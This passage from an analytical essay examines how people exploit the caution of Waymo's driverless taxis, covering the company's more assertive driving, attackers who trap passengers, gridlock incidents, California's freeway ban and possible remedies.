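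There seems to be no public count of how often people step out in front of driverless taxis compared with ordinary cars, so it is hard to know whether Millard-Ball's prediction is coming true where driverless taxis are most common.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

In December 2025, Bindley reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive", in the words of Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo. Ludwick said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that the change was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco. He gave the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. A human driver would cross the double yellow line to get round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

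Waymo also says that assertiveness helps its cars blend in and makes them more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. A car that always yields is very predictable to an observer who knows the rule, but most drivers don't know it. They expect a car to go when its turn comes, so they are unsure what a car that waits will do.

Some pedestrians preferred the old behaviour. One man told Bindley that a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front on a crossing. WDEF reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw another Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but couldn't write a ticket because California law didn't yet let them cite a driverless car.

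The change fits the prediction that a very passive car will struggle in a busy city, but it is weaker evidence that people exploit such cars. Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of letting others take advantage of him. Ludwick's stated reason was disruption, though, and a timid car can disrupt traffic without anyone trying to exploit it. The complaints are anecdotes, so they can't show whether the cars became more dangerous. At the time, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, but a figure that covers so much driving could hide a small increase in risk at crossings.

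### Holding a car in place

The clearest cases of people exploiting the cars' caution don't involve crossing the road. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco stepped in front of a Waymo with three passengers, punched its windows, tried to lift it and shouted that he wanted to kill them. Griffith, in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, reports that the car didn't move because he was so close. Waymo's support staff told the passengers that they wouldn't direct it to drive away while someone stood nearby. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, he moved away, and the car drove off.

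Other passengers have had similar experiences. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and harassed the woman inside while it waited for them to move. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo for about five minutes and demanded that the passenger open the car. In May 2026, two vandals attacked a Waymo in San Francisco for about ten minutes and shattered the windscreen in front of a passenger, Sherman Watson (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

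These attackers gained by keeping the car where it was, not by getting past it, so they weren't playing chicken. Waiting was no longer the safe option for the passengers. The car stops for anyone nearby, which protects a pedestrian who has made a mistake but also helps an attacker.

The attackers may not all have been relying on the rule. The men who stood in front of the car in 2024 probably were, but the man in January may just have been angry. News reports also don't show how often such attacks happen. Waymo called the January attack rare, and it provided 15 million rides in 2025.

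### Standoffs and software failures

Driverless cars have also got stuck without anyone exploiting them. A video posted on 6 December 2025 shows three Waymos blocking a street in San Francisco. *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) reports that one of them was apparently pulling out of a driveway when it and another collided lightly. Both then stopped, and the third couldn't get past. Cars normally stop after a collision, so the incident doesn't show that excessive politeness caused the blockage, even though it looks like a deadlock between identical rules.

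Later that month, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymos caused gridlock because they couldn't get through the junctions. They caused gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when crowds gathered for the fireworks. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that driverless cars had got stuck in traffic lanes and brought key streets to a standstill. Uber, a competitor, also blamed Waymo. Waymo pointed to other big events where its service had worked well.

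The July gridlock is the closest recorded case to the freezing robot problem. But a crowd walking in front of a car blocks it whether or not anyone in the crowd knows how the car will respond. Driverless cars also cause problems for people other than their passengers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found driverless taxis had disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

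In 2026, regulators restricted Waymo after its cars made the opposite error and kept going when they should have held back. On 5 November, three of them drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them starting 11 November. Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in all its markets. The company said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

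The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists earlier failures. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some passed stopped school buses with flashing lights, and nearly 3,900 in June 2026 after some failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. It also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets.

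These mistakes are ordinary software failures that happened without anyone tricking the cars. They give pedestrians a reason not to risk their lives by assuming a car will drive cautiously.

Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless good. The company reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human-driven vehicles (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

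### Remedies and who bears their risk

At present, when someone exploits a driverless car, the people most affected are its passengers, who have to wait and may be in danger if there is an attack. Sudden braking may also harm drivers behind. Griffith mentions a 2023 study that found self-driving cars twice as likely as human drivers to be involved in rear-end collisions, although Waymo disputed this with its own data.

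Making some cars unpredictable would shift the risk to pedestrians. If 100,000 people in a city stepped out in front of driverless cars each day, and one car in 10,000 was firm and failed to stop when it could have, there would be about ten collisions a day. Fewer people would step out once they knew, but small children wouldn't know, and a drunk person might not care. Yoo and Slavkovik hope that manufacturers will openly advertise the ethical principles their cars follow. A company with such a fleet would then have to announce that some of its cars would hit people they could have avoided. California would be very unlikely to approve this, since it barred Waymo from its freeways after incidents in which, by the company's account, nobody was hurt.

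Milder retaliation has a different drawback. A taxi that blocked a pedestrian's or driver's way would also delay its own paying passengers. The car in the one-lane bridge experiment, which punished bullies by making them wait, avoided this problem because it had no passengers.

Assertive driving can help without endangering anyone if the car still brakes in time for a person who doesn't give way. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety sets roughly this limit. Creeping forward shows others that the car is about to go, which is useful when nobody is sure whose turn it is. But if pedestrians learn that the car always stops, those who want to exploit it will ignore the creeping. To keep the signal effective, a company would have to let the car brake later or leave less room. This would save its passengers time but put pedestrians who misjudged the car at greater risk.

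Cities could instead keep people off the road. Millard-Ball mentions fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, which would also inconvenience people who had never taken advantage of the cars. If police caught one illegal crossing in 200, the fine would have to be 200 times as unpleasant as waiting to cross in order to deter people. As an alternative, he suggests giving busy centres over to pedestrians and having cars drop passengers at the edge to walk the rest of the way.

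The law is better suited to deterring attackers, who do more harm and are easier to identify. In 2025, a man faced felony vandalism charges in San Francisco after four documented incidents involving Waymos. But Barmann reports that police classed the attack on Watson's taxi only as malicious mischief, and that they couldn't seek a warrant for the car's video unless Waymo wanted to press charges. Waymo also refused to give Watson the video.

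Cameras are therefore only a partial remedy. The passenger whom the five men surrounded in Los Angeles found it reassuring that the car was recording them, and thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. But a camera can't stop an attack, it deters only people who expect someone to use the recording, and it also films everyone else on the street.

SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) raises the question of whether the car should drive away even at the risk of hitting the attacker or a bystander. Waymo could let its staff move a car slowly when they can see an attack on camera and there is a clear way out. This would put some risk on the attacker, which seems fair, but also on the crowd around the car and on anyone the staff mistook for an attacker. The present rule leaves the risk with passengers. One of the passengers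 trapped in January told Griffith he would avoid Waymo at night unless the company changed its policy.
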